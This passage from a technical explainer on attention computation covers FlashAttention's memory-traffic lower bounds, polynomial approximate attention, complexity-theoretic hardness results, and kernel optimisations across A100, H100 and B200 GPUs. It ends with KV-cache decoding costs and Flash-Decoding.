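In a second experiment, Dao and colleagues timed the forward pass with different numbers of keys per tile. Larger tiles require fewer passes over the queries, and the time fell along with the traffic up to 256 keys. Beyond that, other factors such as arithmetic limited the speed. By the count above, tiles of 64 keys need 16 passes and 6.7 GB of traffic, while tiles of 256 keys need 4 passes and 1.9 GB. Moving 1.9 GB takes about 1 millisecond, roughly as long as the forward pass's matrix arithmetic at the peak rate. Cutting the traffic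 further would not reduce the arithmetic, and much larger tiles would not fit on the chip.

### Lower bounds for exact attention

Dao and colleagues proved that no exact algorithm can improve on the order of N²d²/M transfers for every on-chip memory size M between d and Nd. This is a weak bound because the proof uses only the top of that range, where M is about Nd. There, N²d²/M is also about Nd, and every algorithm needs that many transfers to read its inputs and write its output. For one head with 131,072 tokens and d = 128, Nd is 16.8 million numbers, or 34 MB, but a processor actually has only 100 or 200 KB. The proof left open whether some algorithm could need far fewer transfers with that much memory.

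Saha and Ye (2024) closed this gap in *The I/O Complexity of Attention, or How Optimal is Flash Attention?* by proving that FlashAttention's traffic is optimal, up to a constant factor, whenever M is at least d². Their proof uses the red-blue pebble game, which Hong and Kung introduced in 1981 to study data movement. The game represents a computation as a graph in which each node is a number, connected by arrows to the numbers needed to compute it. A red pebble marks a number in fast memory, and a blue pebble marks one in slow memory. The player has at most M red pebbles and may compute a number only when everything it depends on has a red pebble. Turning a blue pebble red represents a read from slow memory, and turning a red pebble blue represents a write to it. The player tries to finish the computation with as few reads and writes as possible.

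Leaving out constant factors, the argument runs as follows:

1. Cut the run of any algorithm into phases with M transfers each. In one phase, the algorithm can use only the M numbers already on the chip and the M it reads.
2. A score depends on a whole query and a whole key, with d numbers each. About M numbers therefore cover at most M/d queries and M/d keys, which can be paired in M²/d² ways.
3. The algorithm may also finish dot products that it had partly computed before. This adds at most M scores per phase, which is no more than M²/d² if M is at least d².
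4. Computing all N² scores thus takes at least N²d²/M² phases. With M transfers per phase, the total is N²d²/M.

This version assumes that the algorithm multiplies matrices in the standard way. Faster methods, such as Strassen's, combine matrix entries differently and so have a different graph. Saha and Ye covered these methods with a compression argument. If an algorithm could compute too many scores from the M numbers on the chip, those numbers would be a compressed description of the scores. For suitably chosen queries and keys, the scores are too independent of one another to be described that briefly. The bound for these methods is again the smaller of N²d²/M and N², which Saha and Ye proved up to a factor of log² N for matrices of zeros and ones.

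When M is smaller than d², FlashAttention is not optimal because it moves more than N² numbers, so an algorithm might as well write out the score matrix. Saha and Ye's alternative writes out the matrix, computing QKᵀ in square blocks with a side of about √M, and needs on the order of N²d/√M transfers. They proved that this is optimal too. The two formulas both equal N² when M = d². With d = 128, d² is 16,384 numbers, or 33 KB, which fits easily in an A100 processor's memory. With d = 256, it is 131 KB, which fits in 192 KB but not in 100 KB.

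*On Fine-Grained I/O Complexity of Attention Backward Passes* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) used the same pebble game to give the first lower bound for the backward pass, which already had an upper bound from 2022. If the sequence has at least d tokens, the results match those for the forward pass, on the order of N²d²/M when M is at least d² and N²d/√M when M is smaller. FlashAttention is therefore optimal in both directions on chips where M is at least d².

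Dao and colleagues showed that computing only a fraction s of the score matrix's blocks reduces the quadratic term in memory traffic to N²d²s/M. The result is exact attention only if the mask excludes the skipped blocks anyway.

These bounds ignore constant factors, so better kernels can still reduce memory traffic by a constant factor. For example, the change of loop order reduced the number of N by d matrices moved per pass from three to two without changing the growth rate of the total. The table shows how FlashAttention changes the growth rates on a chip with a fixed amount of memory.

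| Quantity | Standard attention | FlashAttention | Growth with N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory beyond inputs and output | order of N² | order of N | changes from quadratic to linear |
| Arithmetic | order of N²d | order of N²d | stays quadratic |
| HBM traffic | order of Nd + N² | order of N²d²/M | stays quadratic, usually with a smaller constant |

### How approximate attention gets below the bound

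Saha and Ye's lower bound applies to algorithms that compute every entry of QKᵀ. In *Approaching I/O-optimality for Approximate Attention*, Papp, Sobczyk and Zouzias (2026) avoid this bound with a method that never computes those entries. They build on Alman and Song's 2023 algorithm, which replaces the exponential in the softmax with a polynomial.

The polynomial lets the algorithm change the order of multiplication. Expanding a polynomial of degree g in the dot product q·k gives a sum of terms, each a product of entries of q times a product of entries of k. If there are r terms, the query parts form an N by r matrix U₁ and the key parts form another, U₂. The product U₁U₂ᵀ then approximates the N by N table of exponentials. Instead of computing that table, the algorithm multiplies U₂ᵀ by V, which gives a matrix with only r rows and d columns, and then multiplies U₁ by the result. The same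 two multiplications, with a column of ones in place of V, give the softmax denominators. This reordering is impossible with an exact exponential, because the program must compute each score before taking its exponential.

If the r by d matrix fits in on-chip memory, the algorithm of Papp and colleagues needs on the order of Nd transfers, the same as reading the inputs and writing the output once. In one of their examples, M is N^0.1 times d, so FlashAttention's traffic grows as N^1.9 and their algorithm's as N. With less on-chip memory, their algorithm's traffic is higher, but it still grows almost linearly with N under Alman and Song's assumptions that d grows no faster than log N and the entries of Q, K and V grow more slowly than √log N.

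The method gives up exactness. It only guarantees that each output number is within a chosen error ε of the true one, and the degree needed for a given error rises with the size of the entries. For example, the Taylor polynomial of degree 4 gives 65 for a score of 5, where the true exponential is 148. (Other polynomials spread the error more evenly over the range.)

The number of terms, r, also grows quickly with the degree g. It equals the binomial coefficient "d + g choose g", which for a typical head dimension of d = 64 is 2,145 at degree 2 and 814,385 at degree 4. Even at degree 2, the r by d matrix has 137,280 entries, more than the 98,304 16-bit numbers that fit in the on-chip memory of one A100 processor. At degree 4, the two large products take about 4Nrd operations, compared with 4N²d for exact attention, so the approximation needs less arithmetic only beyond about 814,000 tokens.

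### Does exact attention need quadratic time?

The traffic bounds do not rule out a different method that finds the exact output without computing all N² scores. Nobody can prove outright that no such method exists, but theorists have shown that if a certain hypothesis about another problem is true, no algorithm for attention is truly subquadratic. A truly subquadratic algorithm has a running time that grows as N^(2−ε) for some fixed ε above zero.

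The usual hypothesis was the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH). It concerns satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies every clause of a logical formula. Trying all assignments takes about 2ⁿ steps. According to SETH, there is no constant c below 2 for which an algorithm can solve the problem in about cⁿ steps for all clause lengths.

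Alman and Song used SETH to show that how fast attention can be computed depends on the size of the entries. As Papp and colleagues describe the result, the polynomial method takes almost linear time if the entries are smaller than √log N. If they are of the order of √log N, then under SETH no truly subquadratic algorithm can approximate attention to within an error that shrinks as a power of N. Entries of that size allow scores of the order of log N, whose exponentials can be as large as N. One token can then outweigh all the others together, so an algorithm cannot ignore it.

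A problem called Orthogonal Vectors links satisfiability to attention. It is the problem of deciding whether two lists of N zero-one vectors contain a pair, one from each list, whose dot product is zero. Splitting a formula's n variables into two halves gives 2^(n/2) possible assignments for each half. Each half's assignments form one list, where an assignment's vector has a 0 for every clause it satisfies and a 1 for every clause it does not. Two vectors from different lists have a dot product of zero exactly when their assignments together satisfy every clause. Since N is 2^(n/2), an algorithm that solves Orthogonal Vectors in N^(2−ε) steps would solve satisfiability in about 2^((1−ε/2)n) steps, which would contradict SETH.

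A short construction shows why fast attention would solve Orthogonal Vectors:

1. Use the first list as queries. Use the second as keys, multiplied by a negative number that makes each score −2 ln N times the dot product. Give all these keys the value 0.
2. Add one more key made of zeros, with the value 1. Its score is 0 and its exponential is 1, so the output for each query is 1/(1 + E), where E is the sum of the exponentials for all the other keys.
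3. If a query has a dot product of zero with some vector in the second list, that key's exponential is 1, and the output is at most 1/2.
4. If it does not, every dot product is at least 1 and every exponential is at most 1/N². Then E is at most 1/N, and the output is at least N/(N + 1), which is close to 1.

Even an attention algorithm with an error of 0.1 could tell the two cases apart. The construction does not reach Alman and Song's exact threshold, because its entries are somewhat larger than √log N, but it assumes only that Orthogonal Vectors is hard.

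That independence became important in October 2026, when several of the field's main hypotheses turned out to be false. First, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two of them. It gave an n^1.9992-time algorithm for 3SUM, which asks whether three of n given numbers add up to zero, and an n^2.9995-time algorithm for APSP, which asks for the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network. Neither result sped up satisfiability or Orthogonal Vectors.

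Their central algorithm multiplies matrices with the same shapes as Q and Kᵀ, but it saves time only when computing a small, specified share of the product's entries. Exact attention needs all of them, or half with a causal mask. The main version also requires N to be at least d¹⁸, which is 2¹⁰⁸ for d = 64.

Later the same month, OpenAI and Anthropic independently found algorithms for satisfiability with any fixed clause length that are fast enough to disprove SETH. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives the running time as 2 to the power of O(n log log n/√log n). The exponent grows more slowly than n, so the weaker Exponential Time Hypothesis is also false. Alman and Song's lower bound still follows from SETH, but because SETH is false, the bound needs a new assumption. The obvious candidate is the conjecture that Orthogonal Vectors has no truly subquadratic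 algorithm.

That conjecture is still open. A fast algorithm for Orthogonal Vectors would give a fast algorithm for satisfiability, but the reduction does not work in the other direction. Chukhin (2026) notes in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* that the new satisfiability algorithms are not known to speed up Orthogonal Vectors. For vectors of length c log N, the best known running time is N^(2−1/O(log c)), which approaches N² as c grows. If the conjecture holds, the construction above rules out truly subquadratic exact attention for inputs with large entries.

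The case for the conjecture has weakened. Besides SETH, researchers had used the Hyperclique Hypothesis, which concerns a generalisation of finding groups of mutually connected points in a network, to argue that Orthogonal Vectors is hard for vectors of moderate length. Fischer refuted that hypothesis in November in *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026).

The Orthogonal Vectors conjecture still has other support. Brunner and colleagues note that a version of SETH with no limit on clause length is still open. The splitting argument works for clauses of any length, so an algorithm for Orthogonal Vectors that took N^(2−ε) steps times a polynomial in the vector length would refute that version too. Zhou (2026), in *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT*, derives the hardness of Orthogonal Vectors from a new hypothesis about formulas whose clauses get longer as the number of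 variables grows. Chukhin proved a restricted form of the conjecture without assuming any hypothesis, showing that circuits with a fixed number of layers of AND and OR gates need nearly N² gates when the vector length is a sufficiently high power of log N. General programs can do much more than such circuits, so this is only modest evidence about attention on a GPU.

None of this leads to a faster attention kernel. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated when OpenAI's satisfiability algorithm starts to differ from trying every assignment. The algorithm is still an exhaustive search for any formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, and no computer could store a larger formula.

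## How the kernels changed with each GPU generation

Since 2022, Tri Dao and a changing group of co-authors have rewritten FlashAttention three times. All four versions compute the same function, but the bottleneck that kept the tensor cores idle changed from one GPU to the next. It shifted from HBM traffic in 2022 to, by 2026, computing the softmax exponential and, in the backward pass, moving data between each processor's on-chip memory and its tensor cores.

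Benchmarks of these kernels give speed in TFLOPs/s, or trillions of floating-point operations per second. They count only the operations in the matrix products, and halve that count when there is a causal mask. Utilisation is the measured speed divided by the GPU's theoretical peak.

### 2022 and 2023: filling the A100

Dao and colleagues tested the first version by training whole models. They trained BERT-large, an early language model from Google, to a target accuracy of 72.0% in 17.4 minutes, compared with 20.0 minutes for the NVIDIA implementation that held the speed record in the MLPerf benchmark. For GPT-2, they compared FlashAttention with two widely used training programs.

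| Model | Hugging Face | Megatron-LM | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 9.5 days | 4.7 days | 2.7 days |
| GPT-2 medium | 21.0 days | 11.5 days | 6.9 days |

For each model size, the three programs reached the same perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text) to within 0.1, as expected of an exact method. Megatron-LM was about twice as fast as Hugging Face's program without FlashAttention, so it is the fairer baseline. FlashAttention made training about 1.7 times as fast as Megatron-LM for both models.

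The first version reached only 25–40% of the A100's peak, according to Dao, while well-tuned matrix multiplication reaches 80–90%. FlashAttention-2 closed most of this gap. It spreads one long sequence over many processors and postpones the softmax division, as described earlier, and it also divides the work differently within each processor.

A processor runs its threads in groups of 32, called warps, and usually assigns four or eight warps to a tile. Warps exchange data through shared memory, NVIDIA's name for the on-chip memory that a kernel manages itself. With four warps, the first version of FlashAttention gave each warp the whole query tile but only a quarter of the keys and values. Each warp computed only a partial sum for every output row, so all four had to write their sums to shared memory, wait for one another and add the results. FlashAttention-2 gives each warp a quarter of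 the queries and all the keys and values, so each warp can complete its own output rows without combining sums with the others.

These changes made FlashAttention-2 1.7 to 3.0 times as fast as its predecessor. It reached 230 TFLOPs/s on an A100, or 73% of the peak, in the forward pass and up to 63% in the backward pass. The gain for a whole model was smaller and depended on the sequence length. Dao trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters and measured the speed per GPU:

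| Sequence length | Without FlashAttention | FlashAttention | FlashAttention-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 tokens | 142 TFLOPs/s | 189 TFLOPs/s | 196 TFLOPs/s |
| 8,192 tokens | 72 TFLOPs/s | 170 TFLOPs/s | 220 TFLOPs/s |

The second version improved on the first by only 4% at 2,048 tokens but by 29% at 8,192, where attention makes up more of the work. (Unlike the kernel benchmarks, these training figures count the masked half of the score matrix as work done, so they overstate the actual arithmetic.)

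### 2024: doing several things at once on the H100

NVIDIA's next data-centre GPU, the H100, has a peak of 989 TFLOPs/s, 3.2 times the A100's. When Dao ran FlashAttention-2 on it unchanged, it reached at most 335 TFLOPs/s, about a third of the peak. In *FlashAttention-3*, Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues (2024) attributed this partly to the kernel's use of old instructions, but mainly to a design that made little use of the H100's ability to work asynchronously. On an H100, a thread can start a memory copy or a matrix product and do other work while dedicated hardware finishes it.

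FlashAttention-3 divides warps into a producer group, which only loads tiles of K and V into a circular buffer in shared memory, and consumer groups, which do the computation. The producer waits only when the buffer is full, and a consumer waits only when its next tile has not arrived. Loading takes few registers (the small stores that hold each thread's working values), so the kernel reassigns most of the producer's registers to the consumers.

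The softmax was a bigger obstacle than loading. An H100 can compute 3.9 trillion exponentials per second, about 1/256 of its rate for matrix operations. With d = 128, attention needs 512 matrix operations and one exponential for every score, so the exponentials take half as long as the matrix products. If the tensor cores sat idle during that time, their utilisation could not exceed two thirds.

Shah and colleagues overlapped the two kinds of work in two ways:

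- **Between groups.** Two consumer groups work on different query tiles. While one does its matrix products, the other does its softmax, and then they swap. This "pingpong" schedule raised the forward speed from 570 to 620–640 TFLOPs/s at 8,192 tokens.
- **Within a group.** The scores for the next block of keys do not depend on the softmax of the current block, so the kernel can compute them early. It then does the softmax for the next block while the tensor cores multiply the current block's weights by V. The price is a second block of scores in the registers, which leaves less room for large tiles.

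In a test with 8,448 tokens, the full kernel ran at 661 TFLOPs/s. Without the overlap within groups, it ran at 582, and without the specialised groups, at 570. With 16-bit numbers, FlashAttention-3 reached up to 740 TFLOPs/s, or 75% of the GPU's peak. It was 1.5 to 2.0 times as fast as FlashAttention-2 in the forward pass and 1.5 to 1.75 times as fast in the backward pass.

### 2026: when exponentials cost as much as matrix products

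NVIDIA's B200, a Blackwell GPU, doubled the tensor cores' rate again, to 8,192 operations per processor per clock cycle. The rate for exponentials stayed at 16 per cycle, and shared memory bandwidth stayed at 128 bytes per cycle. FlashAttention-3 does not run on the B200, because Blackwell dropped the H100's matrix instructions.

Zadouri and colleagues began the design of FlashAttention-4, which they published in March 2026, by counting cycles. For a tile of 128 queries and 128 keys with d = 128, the forward pass needs:

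- **Matrix products:** 4 × 128³ operations at 8,192 per cycle, or 1,024 cycles.
- **Shared memory:** one tile each of Q, K and V, 98,304 bytes in all, at 128 bytes per cycle, or 768 cycles.
- **Exponentials:** 128² at 16 per cycle, or 1,024 cycles.

On an H100, the same matrix products take 2,048 cycles and the exponentials take 1,024. On a B200, each takes 1,024 cycles, so a kernel that ran them one after the other would use at most half of the tensor cores' capacity.

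FlashAttention-4 keeps the alternating schedule, with two tiles of 128 queries per processor. New hardware makes the overlap easier. Each processor has 256 KB of tensor memory, a separate on-chip store for the tensor cores' results. The H100's tensor cores put their results in registers instead. Each thread can now handle a whole row of 128 scores and find the row's maximum without exchanging data with other threads. A separate group of warps, rather than the softmax groups, corrects the running outputs. The kernel also stops the two softmax groups from computing exponentials at the same time, since they would compete for the same units.

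Even with perfect overlap, the exponential units would be busy for as long as the tensor cores, so Zadouri and colleagues also reduced the work outside the matrix products.

### A polynomial in place of the exponential unit

FlashAttention-4 computes some of its exponentials on the GPU's ordinary multiply-add units, which run alongside both the tensor cores and the exponential units. It first converts e^s to a power of two, 2^x, where x = s log₂ e. It then splits x into a whole number n and a fraction f between 0 and 1:

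2^x = 2^n × 2^f

The factor 2^n is almost free. A floating-point number stores its power of two in a separate field, so multiplying by 2^n only means adding n to that field. For 2^f, the kernel uses a cubic polynomial:

2^f ≈ 1 + 0.6951f + 0.2276f² + 0.0771f³

This takes three multiply-add operations. For example, if x = −2.5, then n is −3 and f is 0.5. The polynomial gives 1.41409, while the true value, √2, is 1.41421. Dividing by 8 gives 0.17676 instead of 0.17678.

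The polynomial's relative error is at most 0.009%, about 600 times that of the exponential unit. But the kernel then rounds each weight to a 16-bit number, which introduces an error of up to 0.39%. After rounding, the two methods differ by at most one unit in the last binary digit for 99% of inputs.

Zadouri and colleagues use the polynomial for only 10–25% of the scores in each row because it takes longer than the hardware instruction and needs extra registers. A kernel that runs out of registers has to move values to slower memory. Using the polynomial for a quarter of the scores cuts the exponential unit's time from 1,024 cycles to 768.

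The best share depends on the chip and the number format. The B300, a later Blackwell GPU, computes 32 exponentials per cycle, which halves the time to 512 cycles. *FLAMIA* (2026), which describes attention kernels for low-precision training, turns the polynomial off on the B300 in one 8-bit configuration because its overhead outweighed its benefit. Faster matrix products make the polynomial more useful. In a B200-class kernel that used 4-bit and 8-bit numbers, *MpFA* (2026) measured 417 cycles for exponentials and 384 for both matrix products.

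### Rescaling only after a large jump

Online softmax rescales the running sum l and the running output u whenever a larger score appears. The output has d numbers per query, so each rescaling multiplies a whole vector, and this must happen before the next block's contribution can be added. FlashAttention-4 rescales only when the maximum has risen enough to require a correction by more than a factor of 256.

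When the kernel skips a correction, it keeps the old maximum, r, and subtracts it from the new block's scores as well. The common factor e^(−r) still cancels in u/l, so the result is exact as long as every term uses the same r. If the maximum rises by a larger amount, the kernel corrects both sums as usual.

The earlier worked example had scores of 1 and 3 in the first block and 2 and 5 in the second, with values of 10, 20, 30 and 40. The maximum rises from 3 to 5, which would call for a correction by a factor of only e², or 7.4. The kernel therefore keeps r = 3:

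l = 1.13534 + e^(2−3) + e^(5−3) = 8.89228

u = 21.35335 + 0.36788 × 30 + 7.38906 × 40 = 327.952

Dividing gives 36.88, as before. Both sums are e² times as large as they were with the up-to-date maximum.

The threshold prevents the overflow that a much larger score later in the row could otherwise cause. The largest exponential can now be 256 instead of 1, which is harmless in 32-bit arithmetic. The threads in a warp execute together, so a warp corrects all its rows if any one of them needs it.

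### The backward pass: paired processors and a fixed order

Shared-memory traffic is the bottleneck in the backward pass. For the same tile size, Zadouri and colleagues count 2,560 cycles for the five matrix products, 1,024 for the exponentials, and 3,328 for shared-memory traffic. FlashAttention-4 reduces this traffic with a Blackwell feature that lets two processors compute one matrix product together. Each processor loads half of the second matrix into its own shared memory, and the hardware reads both halves.

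| Shared-memory traffic in the backward pass | One processor | Paired processors |
|---|---|---|
| Reading matrices for the products | 2,048 cycles | 1,536 cycles |
| Writing dS | 256 | 256 |
| Exchanging dS between the processors | 0 | 384 |
| Writing and rereading dQ | 1,024 | 512 |
| Total | 3,328 | 2,688 |

The two processors must exchange data because each holds only its own tile of 128 keys, while each row of dQ, the gradient for the queries, is a sum over all keys. They swap halves of dS, so that each has half of the tile's queries and all 256 of the pair's keys, and can add up the contributions of both key tiles before writing to HBM. The swap takes 384 cycles, but it saves 512 elsewhere and halves the number of atomic additions to dQ. The total time is now only 5% above the time for the matrix products.

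Atomic additions can also make the same training step give slightly different gradients each time, because processors add their contributions to dQ in whatever order they finish, and the rounding of a floating-point sum depends on the order. FlashAttention-4 has a deterministic mode, in which each processor waits for its turn in a fixed order. With a causal mask, the kernel arranges the work so that no processor has to wait before its first write. Zadouri and colleagues report in their paper that this mode reaches up to 75% of the speed of the ordinary backward pass without pairing, while in their blog post they report 85–90% of nondeterministic speed.

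Causal masks also make the work uneven, because later queries attend to more keys. If the kernel starts with the short jobs, a few processors are still working on long ones at the end while the rest are idle, so FlashAttention-4 starts with the longest jobs. The same change made causal attention 4–8% faster on an H200, a GPU of the H100's generation, and 7–14% faster for models in which several query heads share keys and values.

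### From FlashAttention-4 to automated tuning

Zadouri and colleagues report in the conference version of their paper that FlashAttention-4 reached up to 1,613 TFLOPs/s on a B200, or 71% of the GPU's peak. It was up to 1.3 times as fast as version 9.13 of cuDNN, NVIDIA's library, and up to 2.7 times as fast as a kernel written in Triton. The FlashAttention-4 team helped NVIDIA's engineers add the same techniques to cuDNN, and newer versions of cuDNN are about as fast as FlashAttention-4.

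The fixed-shift kernel by Stashuk and colleagues, which does without the running maximum, goes further. When there is no mask, it computes every exponential on ordinary arithmetic units, using a cruder approximation than the cubic polynomial. Across 24 test cases on a B200, it was 7.3% faster than FlashAttention-4 on average (geometric mean):

| | Forward | Backward |
|---|---|---|
| No mask | 13.0% faster | 10.4% faster |
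| Causal mask | 1.5% slower | 8.0% faster |

The best result was 1,787 TFLOPs/s, or 79% of the peak, without a mask at 32,768 tokens. With the causal masks that text-generating models use, the average gain over both passes was only 3.1%. The kernel is also less accurate than FlashAttention-4. Without a mask, its largest relative error was 0.5% in the output and 1.5% in dQ, compared with 0.2% in both for FlashAttention-4.

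AI agents can now do some of this tuning. In *AVO*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 tune the forward pass for the B200 for seven days without human help. The agent had hardware manuals, the source code of FlashAttention-4 and a scoring program that gave zero to any kernel with wrong results. It explored more than 500 ideas and saved 40 versions. The final kernel reached 1,668 TFLOPs/s. With a causal mask, it was 5.0–10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4 and 0.4–3.5% faster than a recent cuDNN. Without a mask, it was slightly faster than cuDNN on long sequences and about as fast on short ones.

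One of the agent's changes partly reversed conditional rescaling. Its kernel had been checking whether each correction was necessary, which forced threads to wait for one another. The agent removed this branch for unmasked blocks, so the kernel now always computes a correction factor for them and sets it to 1 when no correction is needed. This made attention without a mask 8.1% faster and causal attention 1.6% faster. Another change moved a few spare registers from the softmax warps to the warps that correct the output. This made attention without a mask 2.1% faster but had no measurable effect on attention with a mask.

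Chen and colleagues used the same sequence lengths and batch sizes to guide the agent and to test the final kernel, so the kernel may be tuned partly to the benchmark. But the agent adapted the kernel in only about 30 minutes to models whose query heads share keys and values, and the adapted kernel was up to 9.3% faster than FlashAttention-4, which is some evidence of a more general gain.

### Custom masks without a new kernel

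Each rewrite made the kernel harder to modify, which is a problem for researchers who want to try a different mask or adjust the scores before the softmax. PyTorch, the most widely used framework for training neural networks, has a tool for such changes called FlexAttention. A researcher writes the change as a short Python function, and the compiler builds it into an attention kernel. The function might limit attention to nearby tokens, keep separate documents in one sequence apart, or lower a score according to the distance between two tokens.

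FlexAttention was convenient, but it fell further behind the fastest kernels over time. According to PyTorch's *FlexAttention + FlashAttention-4* (2026), its Triton kernels ran at about 80% of FlashAttention-3's speed on the H100 generation when FlexAttention first came out, and at about 60% after both had improved. The gap to the best kernels was wider on Blackwell, because Triton could not express the specialised warps and deep overlap that the hardware needs.

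FlexAttention can now insert the researcher's function into FlashAttention-4. The softmax warps apply it while the scores are in registers, and the kernel uses a list of permitted blocks to determine which tiles to skip. This made FlexAttention 1.2 to 3.2 times as fast as before when arithmetic was the bottleneck. In a test on 64 H100s, the PyTorch team trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 for 1,000 steps with each version, and both runs ended with a loss of about 3.7.

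On Blackwell, the kernel can only skip blocks of at least 256 queries by 128 keys, because each processor handles two query tiles at once. It also cannot train a table of score adjustments, so researchers still need the Triton version for that.

### Kernel gains, hardware gains and the ceiling

The next table compares the best published speeds. The last column shows the GPU's peak speed divided by the measured speed, which is the largest further speedup any kernel could achieve with the same arithmetic on the same chip.

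| Kernel | GPU | GPU's peak (TFLOPs/s) | Best speed (TFLOPs/s) | Utilisation | Room left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention | A100 | 312 | about 125 | 40% | 2.5× |
| FlashAttention-2 | A100 | 312 | 230 | 73% | 1.4× |
| FlashAttention-2 | H100 | 989 | 335 | 34% | 3.0× |
| FlashAttention-3 | H100 | 989 | 740 | 75% | 1.3× |
| FlashAttention-4 | B200 | 2,250 | 1,613 | 71% | 1.4× |
| Fixed-shift kernel | B200 | 2,250 | 1,787 | 79% | 1.3× |

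From FlashAttention-2 on the A100 to FlashAttention-4 on the B200, attention became 7.0 times as fast. The peak speed of the hardware rose 7.2-fold over the same period, so the whole gain matches the growth in hardware, and utilisation stayed about the same. But the new chips would have delivered much less without new kernels. Moving FlashAttention-2 to the H100 unchanged gave only about 1.5 times its A100 speed on a chip with 3.2 times the peak, and FlashAttention-3 supplied most of the rest. (The comparison is rough, because the 335 TFLOPs/s covers both passes and the other figures from FlashAttention-2 onwards cover the forward pass alone.)

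A faster chip may also fail to speed up a kernel that already suits the previous chip. The B300 has 1.5 times the B200's peak speed for 4-bit matrix products, but the same amount of tensor memory. *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026) reports that a 4-bit kernel reached 2,945 TFLOPs/s on the B300 at 32,768 tokens, slightly less than the 2,998 it reached on a GB200, which belongs to the B200's generation.

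FlashAttention-4's forward pass reaches 71% utilisation on the B200, so it could run at most 1/0.71, or about 1.4, times as fast as it does now. That would require every tensor core to be busy in every cycle at full clock speed. Large matrix multiplications, which have no softmax to slow them down, reached 80–90% utilisation on earlier GPUs. If attention reached the same level on the B200, it would run 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast as it does now.

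At a fixed clock speed, the kernel may have even less room for improvement than its 79% utilisation suggests. Stashuk and colleagues profiled it without a mask at 8,192 tokens and found the tensor cores active in 2,048 of every 2,125 cycles, so eliminating all the idle cycles would make it less than 4% faster. Both figures can be right if the chip runs below the clock speed that its theoretical peak assumes, as GPUs do when they reach their power limit. In their tests, the kernel averaged about 1,130 TFLOPs/s with a 750-watt limit and 1,700 with a 1,000-watt limit, although the two tests used different batch sizes and numbers of heads.

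FlashAttention-4 has more room to improve in the backward pass and on short sequences. In the same tests, its forward pass with a causal mask ran at 720 TFLOPs/s, or 32% of the peak, at 1,024 tokens. At 16,384 tokens, its causal forward and backward passes together averaged about 1,330 TFLOPs/s, or 59% of the peak, so attention in training could become at most 1.7 times as fast. Any larger speedup for long sequences would have to come from a faster chip, lower-precision numbers, or less arithmetic.

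## Generating text from a long context and splitting it across processors

The kernel speeds given so far are for training and prefill, where thousands of queries share the same keys. During decoding, each new token has only one query per head, so speed depends mainly on the size of the KV cache and the GPU's memory bandwidth.

### One query against the whole cache

For each cached token, one head reads a key and a value, which together contain 2d numbers, or 4d bytes in a 16-bit format. It does 2d operations to compute the score and another 2d to add the weighted value to the output. The arithmetic intensity is therefore one operation per byte at any context length. An H100 needs about 295 operations per byte to keep its tensor cores busy (989 trillion operations per second divided by a bandwidth of 3.35 TB per second).

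Tiling raises the intensity in prefill because the kernel uses each tile of keys for about 128 queries before discarding it. In decode there is only one query, so no choice of tiles or loop order can reduce the amount of data read. Keeping the scores on the chip also saves little. With 131,072 cached tokens and d = 128, one head's keys and values take up 67 MB and its single row of scores 0.26 MB. Writing and rereading that row twice, as the standard implementation does, would add less than 2% to the traffic.

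### The size of the cache and the time to read it

The number of bytes in the cache per token is

2 × layers × key-value heads × d × bytes per number

where the 2 stands for one key and one value. Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 32 layers and 8 key-value heads with d = 128. In a 16-bit format, each token takes up 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes. At the model's limit of 131,072 tokens, the cache takes up 17.2 GB, slightly more than the model's 16 GB of weights. A million tokens would need 131 GB, while an H100 has 80 GB.

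Kübler, Kurtić and colleagues, in *The State of FP8 KV-Cache and Attention Quantization in vLLM*, timed this model on one H100. (vLLM is a widely used open-source program for running language models on servers.) They sent one request at a time, with inputs of 256 to 125,000 tokens, and fitted a straight line to the results:

time per output token = 6.44 ms + 0.0000437 ms × cached tokens

Most of the constant comes from reading the weights, which takes 4.8 ms at full bandwidth. The slope means the GPU reads one token's 131,072 bytes in 43.7 nanoseconds, a rate of 3.0 TB per second. This is 90% of its peak bandwidth, so a better kernel could read the same cache at most 1.1 times as fast.

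Storing the cache in 8-bit numbers reduces the slope to 54% of its 16-bit value but raises the constant by 0.14 ms, so it saves time only beyond about 7,000 tokens. The table uses the fitted lines for the H100 and the B200.

| Cached tokens | H100, 16-bit cache | H100, 8-bit cache | B200, 16-bit cache | B200, 8-bit cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 6.8 ms | 6.8 ms | 4.1 ms | 4.0 ms |
| 32,768 | 7.9 ms | 7.4 ms | 4.5 ms | 4.3 ms |
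| 131,072 | 12.2 ms | 9.7 ms | 6.3 ms | 5.2 ms |

The cache matters at shorter context lengths when a server handles several conversations at once, because they share the weights but not the caches. Kübler and colleagues also ran eight requests at a time on the H100, each with about 20,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens. If the server reads the weights once and all eight caches in full, the fitted line predicts 13.8 ms per step, but the measured median was 15.2 ms. With an 8-bit cache, the median fell to 12.9 ms and the server produced 15% more tokens per second.

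### Flash-Decoding

A GPU reaches its full bandwidth only when many of its processors fetch data at once. FlashAttention-2 divides a long prompt into thousands of separate jobs. During decoding, however, one conversation on a model with 16 query heads produces only 16 jobs, which leaves at least 92 of the A100's 108 processors idle. Processing more conversations at once would use those processors, but long caches leave little memory for a large batch.

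Dao, Haziza and colleagues (2023), in *Flash-Decoding for long-context inference*, solved this by dividing the cache among processors as well:

1. Split the keys and values into chunks. This moves no data, since a chunk is just a range of memory addresses.
2. For each chunk i, compute attention as if the chunk were the whole context. Write the output o_i to HBM along with L_i, the logarithm of the sum of the chunk's exponentials.
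3. In a second, much smaller kernel, merge the results:

L = log Σ e^(L_i)

o = Σ e^(L_i − L) o_i

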